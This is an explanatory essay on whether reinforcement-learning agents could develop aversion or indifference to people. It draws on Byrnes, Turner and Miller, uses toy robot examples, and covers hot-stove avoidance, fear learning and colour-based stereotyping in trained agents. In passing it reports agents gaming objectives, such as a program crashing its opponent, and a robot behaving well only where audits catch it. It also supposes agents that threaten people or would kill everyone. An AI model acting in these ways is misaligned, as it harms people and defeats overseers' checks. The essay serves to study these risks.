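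The claim that learned concepts end up in unpredictable places also looks sound for brains. People blind from birth develop a very different layout of brain functions, so a circuit wired to the area that represents "person" in sighted people would connect to the wrong area in blind people. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, grants that most people may store a given concept in the same small region, but thinks it very unlikely that they use the same individual neurons. The claim is weaker for machines. A designer, unlike the genome, can search a trained network for units that respond to people and then attach a reward to them, though Turner considers that hard too.

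The third premise is the weakest because it assumes that a fixed circuit has to find the concept, when learning could instead connect the concept to the circuit. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, makes a version of this reply. He points out that animals had systems for regulating hunger, danger and mating long before they had a cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting the bodily states those systems produce. Its concepts would then be tied to the older systems from the start. He says anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing how their own body reacts. Turner concedes that he should have dealt with the older systems, but asks for evidence that genes reach abstract concepts through them. The bodily reaction isn't such evidence, because a person could have acquired it through ordinary learning.

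### From a crude detector to a concept

Byrnes has given the most detailed account of how the connection might form. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two subsystems. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with random connections and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on logic specified by genes. In his account, as described in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the Steering Subsystem has crude senses of its own, including a mostly innate visual system that detects motion, faces and threats. Byrnes links the two subsystems through circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do, using whatever signals in the Learning Subsystem help.

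Suppose the designers of a delivery robot build in an alarm, a fixed program that checks the camera image for two dark spots above a dark bar. It outputs 1 if it finds them and 0 otherwise, and each alarm reduces the robot's reward. The program is so crude that a cartoon face on a poster would set it off.

Meanwhile, the robot's network learns to predict what will happen next in the corridors. Because people greatly affect what happens there, some unit in the network comes to be active whenever a person is around, visible or not. Nobody could have predicted which unit it would be.

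A third component, the assessor, takes input from many of these units and predicts the alarm. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the active units, and all the weights start at 0. Whenever the camera has a clear view, the assessor changes the weight of each active unit by half the prediction error. In an example with just two units, "person around" and "daylight", the robot first meets someone in daylight. The assessor predicted 0 and the alarm was 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. Next, the corridor is light but empty. The assessor predicts 0.5 and the alarm is 0, so the daylight weight drops to 0.25. After three meetings alternating with three empty corridors, the person weight is 0.72 and the daylight weight is 0.14. If the alternation continues, they approach 1 and 0.

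That night, the robot hears footsteps behind a closed door. No face is visible, so the alarm stays at 0. But the person unit is active, so the assessor outputs 0.72. If the designers let this output reduce reward, as the alarm does, the robot now receives a penalty for believing that somebody is there.

With only the alarm, the robot could escape the penalty by pointing its camera at the wall. Byrnes similarly points out that if only the sight of a spider were bad, a person could shut their eyes and feel fine. An assessor removes this escape, as long as it stops learning while the camera faces the wall. Otherwise it would learn that unseen people set off no alarm. Byrnes suggests that in humans, the predictor for other people updates only while built-in detectors detect someone.

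The robot's drive is roughly about people, but it will settle on whatever learned feature best predicts the alarm. If the alarm misses anyone in a helmet, the drive may end up being about bareheaded people. Animals make similar mistakes. A newly hatched chick has a built-in tendency to follow something large that moves nearby, normally its parent, but chicks have attached themselves to humans and even gliders. Byrnes expects similar trouble if designers give an AI built-in sympathy, which could exclude humans or include teddy bears.

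Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope accept that imprinting happens, but Turner replies that it relies on things the senses detect directly, so it doesn't show that genes can access an abstract idea. He challenges his critics to name a crude signal that would reliably lead to the idea of being cheated. That is a fair challenge for cheating, and Byrnes himself rejects an innate drive for status as too abstract. People are an easier case because the senses can detect their faces, voices, way of walking and characteristic touch. Turner and Byrnes therefore disagree less about people than it first appears. Both deny that genes connect a feeling directly to the concept of a person, and Byrnes adds a plausible way for genes to make the connection indirectly.

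The theory of Thought Assessors is still a hypothesis. In its favour, an essay in *Asterisk* cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. A complicated built-in teacher would have to be in these regions. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has also identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. These findings support the idea of built-in social drives, but they don't show that Thought Assessors exist. The essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it far from validated in its details.

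The closest artificial evidence *Asterisk* mentions is a computational model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman published in 2012. The model starts with a simple cue for when one object makes another move, and labels the object causing the movement as a likely hand. It then uses hands and a built-in face detector to work out where people are looking. This supports the idea that a crude cue can lead to a useful concept. But the model has no drives, so it doesn't test whether a feeling would follow the concept.

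### Miller's objection

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, regards Turner's argument as a failure of imagination. If genes couldn't produce a fear of death because they can't locate it in the adult brain, he argues, they couldn't produce a heart either. Genes don't have to inspect a finished spine or retina to build one. They set off a long chain of development, and natural selection keeps the versions that work.

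A reader of Miller's critique pointed out that this answers a different question. Turner asks what genes build when evolution favours animals that avoid death, and he doesn't deny that it can favour them. Babies are born with a blink reflex, so genes can evidently specify that circuit. They aren't born afraid of death in the abstract, or wanting banknotes, so developing that fear or desire must involve a good deal of learning. Hearts don't help explain this, because a heart doesn't have to connect to an idea that its owner will acquire years later.

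Miller also appeals to behaviour genetics. Psychological traits are heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for part of the differences between people, and for behavioural traits this part tends to grow between childhood and adulthood. Miller says Turner and Pope's theory implies that this part should shrink, since on their view genes set up a simple reward system and people learn the rest from experience. Byrnes finds the increase unsurprising. Someone whose innate rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing can't become an authoritarian before hearing of them, and an adult has heard more ideas than a child, so differences in innate rewards can take decades to show. Pope's rough guess is that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values.

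Heritability is evidence that genes matter to social attitudes, but it doesn't show whether what is built in is an idea of people or a reward that leads most learners to similar attitudes. Miller argues more convincingly that evolution can produce the behaviour without the idea. For example, jumping spiders have extra backward-facing eyes that detect predators, which protects them from death without any circuit for "death". Turner agrees that evolution could shape minds that tend to care more about their own group.

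A search over reward functions can do the same in machines. The parcel robot whose simulated life was too short ended up with a penalty for being near people, though people weren't part of the goal behind the search. Byrnes doubts that developers will run such searches on large systems, because a single training run is already expensive and evolution needed an enormous number of tries. He expects them to write reward functions by hand and use search only to tune a few settings.

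### Without social drives, indifference

Byrnes expects an agent not to care about people at all unless someone gives it a drive about them. He argues this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence. An AI that could found companies and run them for years would need a better way to choose actions than picking them at random. Byrnes sees only two ways that work in practice: searching for actions that bring about some objective, as reinforcement learning and planning do, or imitating skilled humans. A search gives no weight to anything missing from the objective, so if people's welfare is missing, the agent will help or harm people according to which serves the objective better.

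One of his examples is a program evolved to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. It learned to request moves so far away that its opponent's program crashed, and then won by default. It did this because its objective counted wins, not because it had any aversion to the opponent.

Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to describe callous indifference rather than cruelty. An ordinary objective gives an agent no more reason to be hostile to people than to be kind to them. Byrnes attributes both hostility and kindness in humans to social instincts, and *Neuroscience of human social instincts* lists spite, compassion and friendship among the things that depend on them.

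An agent without social drives can still acquire an instrumental aversion to people if they reduce its reward or might switch it off. Byrnes's argument is evidence against such an agent spontaneously disliking people for their own sake. This is only partly reassuring, because he expects a capable enough agent of this kind to kill everyone even if it has no dislike of people.

The argument doesn't require the agent to maximise its reward exactly. An agent that has a confused mix of goals, or that often makes mistakes, will be just as indifferent to people unless its goals include concern for them. Byrnes's position is therefore compatible with Turner's view that reward doesn't necessarily become the goal.

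Byrnes exempts systems that mainly imitate humans, because most humans aren't ruthless. He includes today's language models, on the contested view that almost all their abilities come from predicting human text. One reader objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of their training, and that a model which began by imitating people might keep human-like concerns as it grew more capable. Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which millions of models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asked what would let them invent new sciences. He says something would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and if it judged by results, the influence of the original human text would gradually fade. The reader replied that humans also keep ideas that get results but still have social instincts, so good imitations of humans might too. Neither cites an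 experiment. The many programs that have exploited their objectives show that trained agents disregard what the objective leaves out, but these are mostly small systems in toy worlds.

### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks the usual ways of trying to fix this by adding people's welfare to the reward will fail because almost every reward function in use is behaviourist, meaning that it depends only on what the agent outwardly does and what happens as a result. For example, a behaviourist penalty for lying in practice applies only when the agent is caught.

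The same goes for penalising an aversion. Suppose a delivery robot leaves occupied houses until last because the time saved is worth 1 point per house, and the company deducts 5 points whenever an audit catches it. On streets where audits catch every case, delaying a house earns 1 − 5 = −4 points, so the robot stops doing it. Where audits catch one case in ten, delaying a house earns an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, so the robot keeps doing it. The company sees good behaviour on the streets it audits closely, but the robot still has the aversion.

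A non-behaviourist reward depends at least partly on what is going on inside the agent, such as its beliefs and plans. Some already exist, such as curiosity rewards, which an agent receives for encountering things its own model failed to predict. Byrnes thinks human social drives also depend on thoughts. Someone may realise an hour after a puzzling remark that it was a compliment, and feel pleased then, although nothing outside them has changed. Byrnes also imagines having a button that would hurt aliens too far away ever to affect him. Pressing it would still feel bad, because he would know they were suffering.

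Rewards of this kind can create aversions as easily as they create sympathy. The robot with the assessor is penalised for believing that a person is near, so its dislike of company persists when nobody is in sight. Sympathy can also lead to avoidance. If it's unpleasant to believe that someone is suffering, one easy way to relieve the feeling is to stop thinking about them. Byrnes says that people constantly choose between empathising and shutting others out, mostly without noticing, and that the choice depends partly on which feels better. A nursing robot with strong built-in sympathy might come to avoid the sickest patients.

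Byrnes doesn't claim to have a reward function that would make an AI care about people. A reward that depends on thoughts needs some way to read them, most likely another trained network. He warns that an agent working hard to maximise such a network's output tends to find bizarre ways to do it.

### Could empathy, or resentment, be learned?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special drive because it follows naturally when an agent learns to predict its own rewards. On his account, an agent that has learned that being crushed is bad will also react badly to seeing someone else crushed, because the two situations are similar. *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes's reply, quotes his view that the ability to feel others' emotions as one's own didn't have to evolve for its social benefits.

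Byrnes answers that being hurt and seeing someone else hurt aren't very similar, and that brains can easily attach different feelings to things that are somewhat alike, as when people love feta and hate tofu. Continued learning should also teach an agent to value the two situations differently. Suppose a robot values being crushed at −5, and the similarity gives watching a person being crushed a value of −2. Watching brings the robot no reward or penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no later reward to consider, the value shrinks by a tenth each time the robot watches, and after 20 times it is −0.24. Millidge's effect could still matter in an agent that stops learning early or rarely sees anyone hurt, but it looks too fragile to rely on.

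Turner and Pope also think that most human values are learned, although they give built-in rewards a larger role than Millidge does. They describe values as rules of thumb that apply in particular contexts and grew out of simple inborn rewards. On this view, an agent's attitude to people depends heavily on what happened when it was with them. This does not necessarily mean that a machine people treat badly will come to resent them.

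One objection is that this is anthropomorphic. In his 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*, Murray Shanahan wrote that an artificial general intelligence needn't behave as if it had empathy or emotion at all. Resentment in particular looks like a specialised human trait. Jacob Cannell, another of Turner's critics, treats anger and vengeance as forms of a punishment mechanism that makes people retaliate even when doing so harms them. A machine without that mechanism has no reason to retaliate at its own expense. Byrnes is equally sceptical that machines would return people's kindness, because he sees no reason for them to do so without drives that respond to it.

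This objection rules out resentment but not aversion. If someone kicks a robot and the kick lowers its reward, the robot will learn to keep away from that person, and maybe from others like them, without holding a grievance. It could even learn to threaten people if threats stopped the kicks. If the kicks don't affect its reward or anything else it learns from, it will learn nothing from them, however cruel they look. A system trained on human writing is a partial exception, since it may copy the way resentful people behave.

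### Which designs make dislike of people likely

These writers' arguments imply a ranking of designs by how likely they are to produce a dislike of people, though none of the writers states one. Turner and Byrnes both give reason to think that an agent like the warehouse robot, whose reward people never affect, is unlikely to dislike them. But by Miller's argument, the robot could be averse to people from the start if it came from a long search in which agents that avoided people scored better.

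If people regularly get in the robot's way, it is likely to avoid them on every view. For Byrnes, avoiding them would be a means to an end. Turner's account is more compatible with the avoidance becoming a habit that continues after people stop interfering.

A fixed penalty triggered by a crude face detector also makes avoidance likely, but on Turner's view the robot would avoid whatever sets off the detector. It might have no aversion to people standing behind it. Byrnes would expect a real dislike of people if the designers added an assessor and let its predictions reduce reward. That design is the clearest case of a built-in drive that ends up being about people, and designers could build it by accident while trying to make a robot keep a safe distance even from people it can't see.

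Human-like social drives make both affection and spite possible. Byrnes thinks designers can and should leave out the drives behind spite and keep those behind sympathy and the wish for approval. One of his readers doubts the drives can be separated so cleanly and suspects that whatever teaches an agent to recognise friends will also teach it to recognise enemies. If that's right, designing a machine to care about people would also make it more likely to hate some of them.

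## How a few bad outcomes become lasting avoidance

One or two bad outcomes can be enough to make an agent avoid people, even if it has no built-in drive about them and they are good for it on average. This can happen because an agent that stops dealing with people also stops learning about them.

### An agent that stops asking for help

Suppose an office robot can do each task alone or ask a person for help. Half the time, the person helps and the robot receives a reward of +3. The other half, the person is busy, and the robot loses time and receives −1. Asking therefore gives an average reward of +1, while working alone always gives 0. The robot knows the reward for working alone but has to learn the value of asking. Its estimate of that value starts at 0.5 and moves halfway toward the reward each time it asks (a learning rate of 0.5). The robot is greedy, meaning it always takes the action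 with the higher estimate and never explores.

Since 0.5 is more than 0, the robot asks on its first task. If the person is busy, the estimate drops to (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25. Working alone now looks better, so the robot never asks again and the estimate stays at −0.25. Half of such robots stop asking after this single trial.

For the other half, the first outcome raises the estimate to 1.75. One bad outcome would then lower it to 0.375, and the robot would ask again. A second bad outcome in a row would lower it to −0.31, and the robot would stop asking. More successes don't prevent this, because the estimate always stays below 3, and two bad outcomes in a row bring any such estimate below 0. With even odds, it takes six tries on average to get two bad outcomes in a row. These robots therefore ask six more times on average, and the average over all robots is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 requests. Every robot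 eventually gives up on an action worth +1 per task.

The starting value changes how long this takes. If a robot starts at 2, one bad outcome lowers its estimate to 0.5, so it always asks a second time. A quarter of these robots stop after two trials, and the average rises to six. A robot that starts at −0.1 never asks.

A robot that learns more slowly also takes longer to give up. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0.5, it needs at least four bad outcomes before it stops asking. Once its estimate is near the true value of 1, it takes seven in a row. But 14 bad outcomes in a row would make it stop from any estimate below 3, and a robot that keeps asking will eventually have such a run.

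### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March called this pattern the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the name to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one.

The effect occurs because the robot learns how well asking works only by asking. If it overrates asking, it asks, and the outcomes bring the estimate down over time. But if it underrates asking, the underestimate remains, because the robot works alone and never sees outcomes that would raise it.

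Denrell and March found that learning of this kind is biased against risky options and new ones. Risky options have more variable outcomes, so they are more likely to look bad early on. If asking gave a reward of exactly +1 every time, no robot that started at 0.5 would ever stop. People are less predictable than most things a robot deals with, so the robot is more likely to underrate a person than a shelf or a lift of the same average value. Someone watching the robot might think it disliked risk, although nothing in its reward or its learning rule penalises variation.

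Denrell and March also found that the bias weakens when learning is slower, less precise or based on less reliable memory. But these conditions also make the learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

Some designs deliberately accept the bias to avoid that downside. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) describes an algorithm that permanently rules out an action after a single bad signal. In one example, one action always gives a reward of 1, and another alternates between equally long runs of +5 and −10. A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate keeps switching to and from the second action, which loses 2.5 on average, while Ameloot's algorithm drops it at the first loss. The same algorithm would make the office robot stop asking after the first busy person, after an average of two requests, because it ignores the times when asking gave a reward of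 +3.

Ameloot's algorithm attaches its ban to features of the situation, so one bad encounter could count against everyone who shares one of those features. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports simulations and an experiment in which a similar bias arose because people attended to only some features of the things they were sorting.

Denrell applied the idea to impressions of people in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005). People are more likely to keep seeing someone they like, so a bad first impression tends to last longer than a good one. A colleague or neighbour they can't avoid has more chances to correct a bad impression. This may partly explain why people think better of those who live or work near them, and worse of groups they rarely meet.

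People are slow to return to an option that has improved, even when they can see what it would have paid. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* compared people facing an option that improved over time with people facing one that got worse. Participants who saw only the payoff of the option they chose made the better choice in the second period 44 per cent of the time when the option was improving and 67 per cent when it was getting worse. Other participants also saw what the option they passed up would have paid, which should remove the hot stove effect. They made the better choice 52 and 64 per cent of the time, respectively. The gap shrank from 23 points to 12, so missing information seems to account for about half of it.

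### Avoiding less than completely

Many learners don't drop an option altogether. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when the first can't supply enough. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) uses this case, among others, to introduce a more general version of the theory, in which a bad impression reduces contact without ending it.

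In his main example, a learner observes two payoffs from an option whose payoffs have a true average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the average of the two is positive, the learner observes ten more payoffs; otherwise, it observes only one more. It then takes the unweighted average of all the payoffs. The expected value of this final average is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up with a negative one.

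Suppose the true average payoff is 0, and one learner's first two payoffs average +1 while another's average −1. The first learner has a total of 2 and sees ten more payoffs, which add nothing on average, so its expected final average is 2/12, or 0.17. The second has a total of −2 and sees only one more payoff, so its expected final average is −2/3, or −0.67. Both started equally far from the true average, but the first learner collected enough evidence to correct most of its error.

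For a learner that divides good starts from bad ones at 0, the expected bias is

−σ√k (h − l) / [√(2π) (k + l)(k + h)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, k is the number in the first sample, and h and l are the numbers observed after a good and a bad start. The bias is proportional to σ, so it is worst for unpredictable partners. It vanishes if the learner collects the same amount of evidence either way, and it turns positive if the learner looks harder after a bad start.

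Most learners can end up pessimistic even if they rationally give small samples less weight. Denrell simulated Bayesian learners, which combine their evidence with a correct prior belief about what options are usually worth. Half of the options were worth less than 0, but 53.4 per cent of learners believed theirs was, and 57.7 per cent did so when the payoffs were noisier. The learners' beliefs were still right on average, because the pessimists had seen less evidence and so held milder beliefs than the optimists. A company that checked only its robots' average belief about people would therefore miss a pessimistic majority.

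### How fear blocks correction

A built-in fear response can make the office robot stop asking before its estimate falls below 0.

Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, built a model of such a response to investigate why brains have a separate system for learning fear. One part of the model is an ordinary Q-learner. The other part learns only from punishment, p, which equals 1 when the reward is −1 and equals 0 for any reward that isn't negative. It keeps a fear value V for each state:

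V ← V + α(p + γV′ − V)

Here V′ is the fear value of the next state. Some actions in each state count as withdrawal, and the model treats this as innate. The agent's preference for each action is

- (1 − ω)Q + ωV for withdrawing
- (1 − ω)Q for any other action

where ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight of fear. The higher an action's preference, the more likely the agent is to take it.

Suppose the office robot has this fear system and starts with an estimate of 2. The first person it asks is busy, so its estimate drops to 0.5. Without fear, it would ask again. But the outcome also raises its fear from 0 to 0.5. With ω at 0.6, its preference for asking is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and its preference for withdrawing to work alone is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it now leans towards withdrawing.

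How long the fear lasts depends on where the robot goes, because the rule updates a state's fear value only while the agent is in that state. If the robot keeps working beside the person and nothing bad happens, its fear halves with each task. After one task, it leans towards asking again. If it moves to a room where it never meets anyone, its fear of being near people stays at 0.5. Good experiences don't reduce the fear any faster than uneventful ones, because the fear system treats a reward of +3 as 0.

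### Fixed and flexible fear

Mahajan and colleagues compared a fixed weight on fear with one that depends on uncertainty. In the flexible version, the weight ω is a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, multiplied by a constant and capped at 1. The average ignores whether outcomes were better or worse than expected. Fear therefore has the most influence when the agent's predictions are poor, and less as they improve.

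They first tested both versions on a grid where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for stepping on a painful square, and one move in ten slipped sideways. The agents learned over 1,000 episodes, and the team averaged the results over ten runs. Raising the fixed weight to 0.5 reduced the total pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9, the agent took so long to find the goal that it ran into more pain on the way. The flexible agent was almost as safe as the agent with a fixed weight of 0.5 and needed far fewer steps. Its weight settled at 0.42 because the random slips kept it from ever predicting its moves perfectly.

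In a maze with two rewards, constant fear kept agents from learning the full value of the better route. A reward of 0.1 lay on the left and a reward of 1 lay on the right behind painful squares, and crossing those squares subtracted at least 0.5. The right-hand reward was still slightly better overall, and an agent without fear reached the two about equally often. As the fixed weight on fear rose, agents went right less often, so the value of the larger reward spread less to the squares leading up to it, and agents underestimated that route.

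The flexible version did better because an agent needs the most caution early on, when it knows least, and a fixed weight applies the same caution in every episode. But the running average and the fear value both belong to a state and change only when the agent visits it. An agent that avoids a place completely after one shock would keep both its fear of the place and its uncertainty about it. Flexible fear therefore helps only if the agent sometimes returns. The comparison also somewhat favoured flexible fear, because the team tuned that method's two settings separately for each environment. They claim only that some settings work well.

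The team then looked for flexible fear in people. In virtual reality, 28 volunteers met jellyfish of four colours and chose whether to touch each one or pull their hand back. The right choice, which prevented an electric shock 80 per cent of the time, was to touch one colour and pull back from another. The other two colours gave shocks half the time whatever the person did for the first half of the 240 trials, after which they also had a right choice. The volunteers received 89 shocks on average, compared with 120 expected from random choices and about 66 from perfect ones.

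So far, the human evidence for flexible fear is suggestive at best. Direct measures of a bias towards pulling back showed nothing statistically significant. The evidence comes from fitting models to people's choices and reaction times, where the flexible version fitted better than the fixed one. Including an overall leaning towards one of the two actions, in most people towards touching, improved the fit more than flexible fear did. Control also only increased during the experiment, so the fitted weight of fear could have fallen because people got used to the task. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would also include cues that become less predictable.

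They propose that anxiety and chronic pain may involve a failure to reduce fear as the world becomes more predictable. Someone who avoids moving an injured back may never discover that it has healed. Human learning could make the first bad experience matter even more. Yamamori and Robinson report that models in which the learning rate rises after a surprise usually explain human fear learning better than models with a fixed rate. With their example settings, one unexpected shock raises the rate from 0.3 to 0.51, so a second shock soon afterwards would have a much larger effect. In the office example, two bad outcomes in a row were enough to stop the asking.

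### When more experience removes the effect

Unlike a robot that learns alone from a handful of trials, a large system can train on millions of episodes, explore deliberately and share experience among many copies. Under some conditions, such training corrects for a little early bad luck, as one might expect.

Sharing experience helps a great deal. Suppose 100 office robots ask for help at the same time and move a shared estimate halfway to their average outcome. That average has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The shared estimate would fall from 0.5 to below 0 only if the average were under −0.5, which is more than seven standard deviations below the mean and practically never happens. But if the shared estimate starts at −0.1, none of the 100 robots asks. Sharing also fails if all the copies have bad experiences for the same reason. For example, untrained robots might interrupt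 people so clumsily that almost every early request goes wrong, and they might give up before they learn to ask politely.

When learning is fast, occasional exploration doesn't prevent long periods of avoidance. Suppose a robot has a learning rate of 0.5 and still asks on 5 per cent of tasks when its estimate is below 0. It needs two such requests on average to get a good outcome, which takes 40 tasks. It then asks on every task until two bad outcomes in a row push its estimate below 0 again, which takes six tasks on average. Overall, it asks on 8 tasks in every 46, or 17 per cent. If its developers stopped its training at a random moment and switched off exploration, they would have an 87 per cent chance of deploying a robot that never asks.

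Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, give a formula for how learning speed and exploration combine. In their task, a safe option always pays 1 and a risky one pays 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A parameter β sets how strongly the learner favours the option that looks better, from 0 for random choice up to very high values for greedy choice. In the long run, the learner comes to prefer the safe option, which is the worse one, if

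α(β + 1) > 2

With a learning rate of 0.5, this happens once β exceeds 3. At β = 3, the learner still explores a lot, choosing an option that looks worse by 0.5 about 18 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, it doesn't happen until β exceeds 19, where choices are close to greedy. Slow learning can therefore protect an agent that hardly explores, although the agent also takes longer to learn anything else.

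Copying other learners can also help. In Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's simulations, agents that sometimes copied the most common choice in their group, without seeing the rewards others got from it, were less likely to get stuck on the safe option. Online experiments with 585 people were consistent with this prediction. Very strong copying could make the problem worse by amplifying the group's existing preference.

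A greedy learner can do well without deliberate exploration if its situations vary enough. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) cites a large comparison of methods for contextual bandits, which are problems where the learner sees a description of the situation before each choice. The greedy method came an extremely close second. Suppose the office robot estimates the value of asking as a base amount plus an amount that grows with the task's difficulty. Bad luck may push the base amount too low, but asking will still look worthwhile when a task is hard enough. The outcome then corrects the base amount, and with it the estimate for easy tasks.

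*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) shows that, with two options and enough variety of this kind, the greedy method learns at the best possible rate. Without that variety, it may never learn the true values. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (2018) derives a similar guarantee from two conditions. Situations must vary in every respect that the estimates depend on, and an option that is best must have a fair chance of looking best to the learner. The second condition requires estimates that are already roughly accurate, so it can fail when the innate prior is very pessimistic. For example, the robot's base amount could start so low that no task would ever be hard enough to make it ask.

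Whether the greedy method succeeds also depends on the form of the estimate. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) finds that success seems to need both varied situations and a formula with a fixed set of parameters, like the robot's base amount and difficulty term. If the learner can assume only that similar situations have similar values, the greedy method fails in almost every problem. Failure here means that the learner has some chance of getting stuck for ever. That chance may be tiny, but it can also be large. If the office robot kept a plain average of its outcomes and met the same situation every time, there would be about a 54 per cent chance that it would permanently stop asking.

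These theorems describe much simpler learners than a large neural network, but they indicate when its training is likely to leave an aversion in place. If the network treats help on hard tasks and help on easy tasks as related, good outcomes on hard tasks will also improve its estimate of help on easy ones. Otherwise, it can learn to ask for help on hard tasks and still avoid people on easy ones. Long training may not correct an aversion either, because Denrell's bias fades as the learner collects more samples of the disfavoured option. An agent that trains for a million episodes but deals with people in 20 of them has only 20 chances to correct a bad impression.

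## How avoidance spreads from individuals to a class

Those 20 meetings would be with particular people, perhaps three or four members of staff. Whether the meetings change how the agent treats everyone else depends on how it stores what it learns.

If an agent kept a table with a separate value estimate for each person, a bad meeting with one porter would lower only that porter's estimate. The agent would never form an aversion to a class, but it would also have no learned estimate for anyone it met for the first time. A neural network instead computes all its estimates from the same set of weights. If a bad meeting changes a weight that responds to yellow jackets, the estimate changes for everyone in a yellow jacket. Designers want this sharing because it also lets a robot open a door it has never seen.

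### Which trait carries the blame

Suppose a robot chooses partners to help it carry loads, and estimates what each one is worth as

3 + w₁ × colour + w₂ × record

Colour is 1 for a purple partner and 0 for a teal one. Record is 0.2 for a partner who has let the robot down before and 0 for one who hasn't. The signal for a bad record is weak because the robot has to remember who did what, whereas it can see colour at a glance. Both weights start at 0 and change by the same rule as in the wet-floor example, with a learning rate of 0.2. In that example, the rule attributed more of the bad outcome to the more noticeable cue.

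The reward depends only on conduct. A partner with a bad record brings 0 and one with a clean record brings 3, but so far every unreliable partner has been purple and every reliable one teal. With the first purple partner, the robot expects 3 and receives 0, an error of −3. The colour weight drops to −0.6 and the record weight to −0.12. The robot now values a purple stranger with a clean record at 2.4 and a teal partner with a bad record at 2.98.

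If the pattern continues, the weights settle at −2.88 and −0.58. The robot then values a reliable purple partner at 0.12 and an unreliable teal one at 2.88, though the true values are 3 and 0. It perfectly predicts the partners it actually meets, so no error remains to shift weight from colour to conduct. Ten meetings with reliable purple partners would raise its estimate for them to 2.7, but a robot free to choose will pick teal partners and miss the experience that would correct its estimate, which is known as the hot stove effect.

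Weights of 0 and −15 would be correct and would fit the same experience equally well. The robot doesn't find them because its learning rule has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some explanations over others that fit the data just as well. Starting from 0, the rule ends at the smallest weights that fit. This bias towards simplicity favours whichever feature has the strongest signal. Researchers call a feature like colour a shortcut because it predicts well in training but isn't what matters.

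Limited memory makes the bias worse, because a robot that can't remember past meetings attributes bad outcomes entirely to its partners' colour. Storing reputations by colour also takes less memory: a yes-or-no reputation for each of two colours takes two entries, compared with 100 for 100 individual partners. *Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* (2022) presents an evolutionary model based on this advantage, in which players can stereotype some of the others with less cognitive effort than it takes to track them individually.

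The robot in the example starts with two defined classes, but a learner may have to work out which groups exist. Gershman and Cikara (2022) call this structure learning and use it to explain changes in human stereotypes. If one purple partner behaves very differently from the others, such a learner might treat that partner as a special case and keep its expectations of the rest unchanged.

### The boat race

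Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested trained agents in a world where the agents could see both colour and conduct, and only conduct mattered. The world is based on the philosopher David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat. Six players repeatedly cross a river in two-seat boats, collecting apples that give reward. Before each race, they have 65 time steps to walk about and choose a boat. Once two players are in place, nobody else can force their way in. The players then have 230 steps to cross.

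If both players paddle, the boat moves one square every three steps. A player can also flail, which has a 10 per cent chance of moving the boat at each step and gives a paddling partner a penalty of 0.5. A good partner therefore paddles, and the researchers call paddlers cooperators and flailers defectors.

Every player is either purple or teal and wears a badge, a small two-by-two pattern that identifies it within an episode. The badges change every episode, so an agent has to learn each time which badge belongs to a good rower.

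The researchers first trained bots that always paddled (cooperators) or always flailed (defectors). They then assembled communities of 20 bots, half purple and half teal, and half cooperators and half defectors. The communities differed only in how many purple bots were cooperators, from none to ten, with five meaning no link between colour and conduct. Each new learner trained in one community, alongside five of its bots in each episode.

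The learners had four architectures. Two used the learning algorithm A3C, and two used a more advanced one, V-MPO. One of each pair also had an LSTM, which carries information forward in time and so gives the network a memory of earlier races. For each architecture, the team trained a purple and a teal learner in each of the 11 communities, once with two-race episodes and once with eight-race episodes, making 44 learners per architecture and 176 in total.

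Each learner then played 50 test episodes with unfamiliar bots whose colour had no connection with their conduct. Any preference for a colour in these tests had to come from training. To measure it, the researchers counted how often the learner shared a boat with each of the four kinds of bot, and calculated a discrimination index:

|PC − TC| + |PD − TD| − |PC − PD| − |TC − TD|

PC is the count for purple cooperators, TD the count for teal defectors, and so on. The first two terms measure sorting by colour and the last two measure sorting by conduct. If a learner shares a boat 20 times with teal cooperators, 20 times with teal defectors and five times with each kind of purple bot, its index is 15 + 15 − 0 − 0 = 30. If it instead rides 20 times with cooperators of each colour and five times with defectors of each colour, its index is −30. In simulations, a player choosing at random almost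 always scored between −10 and 10, and one choosing only by colour scored between 28 and 48.

| Races per episode | Memory | Index in first race | Index in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 17.8 | 14.1 |
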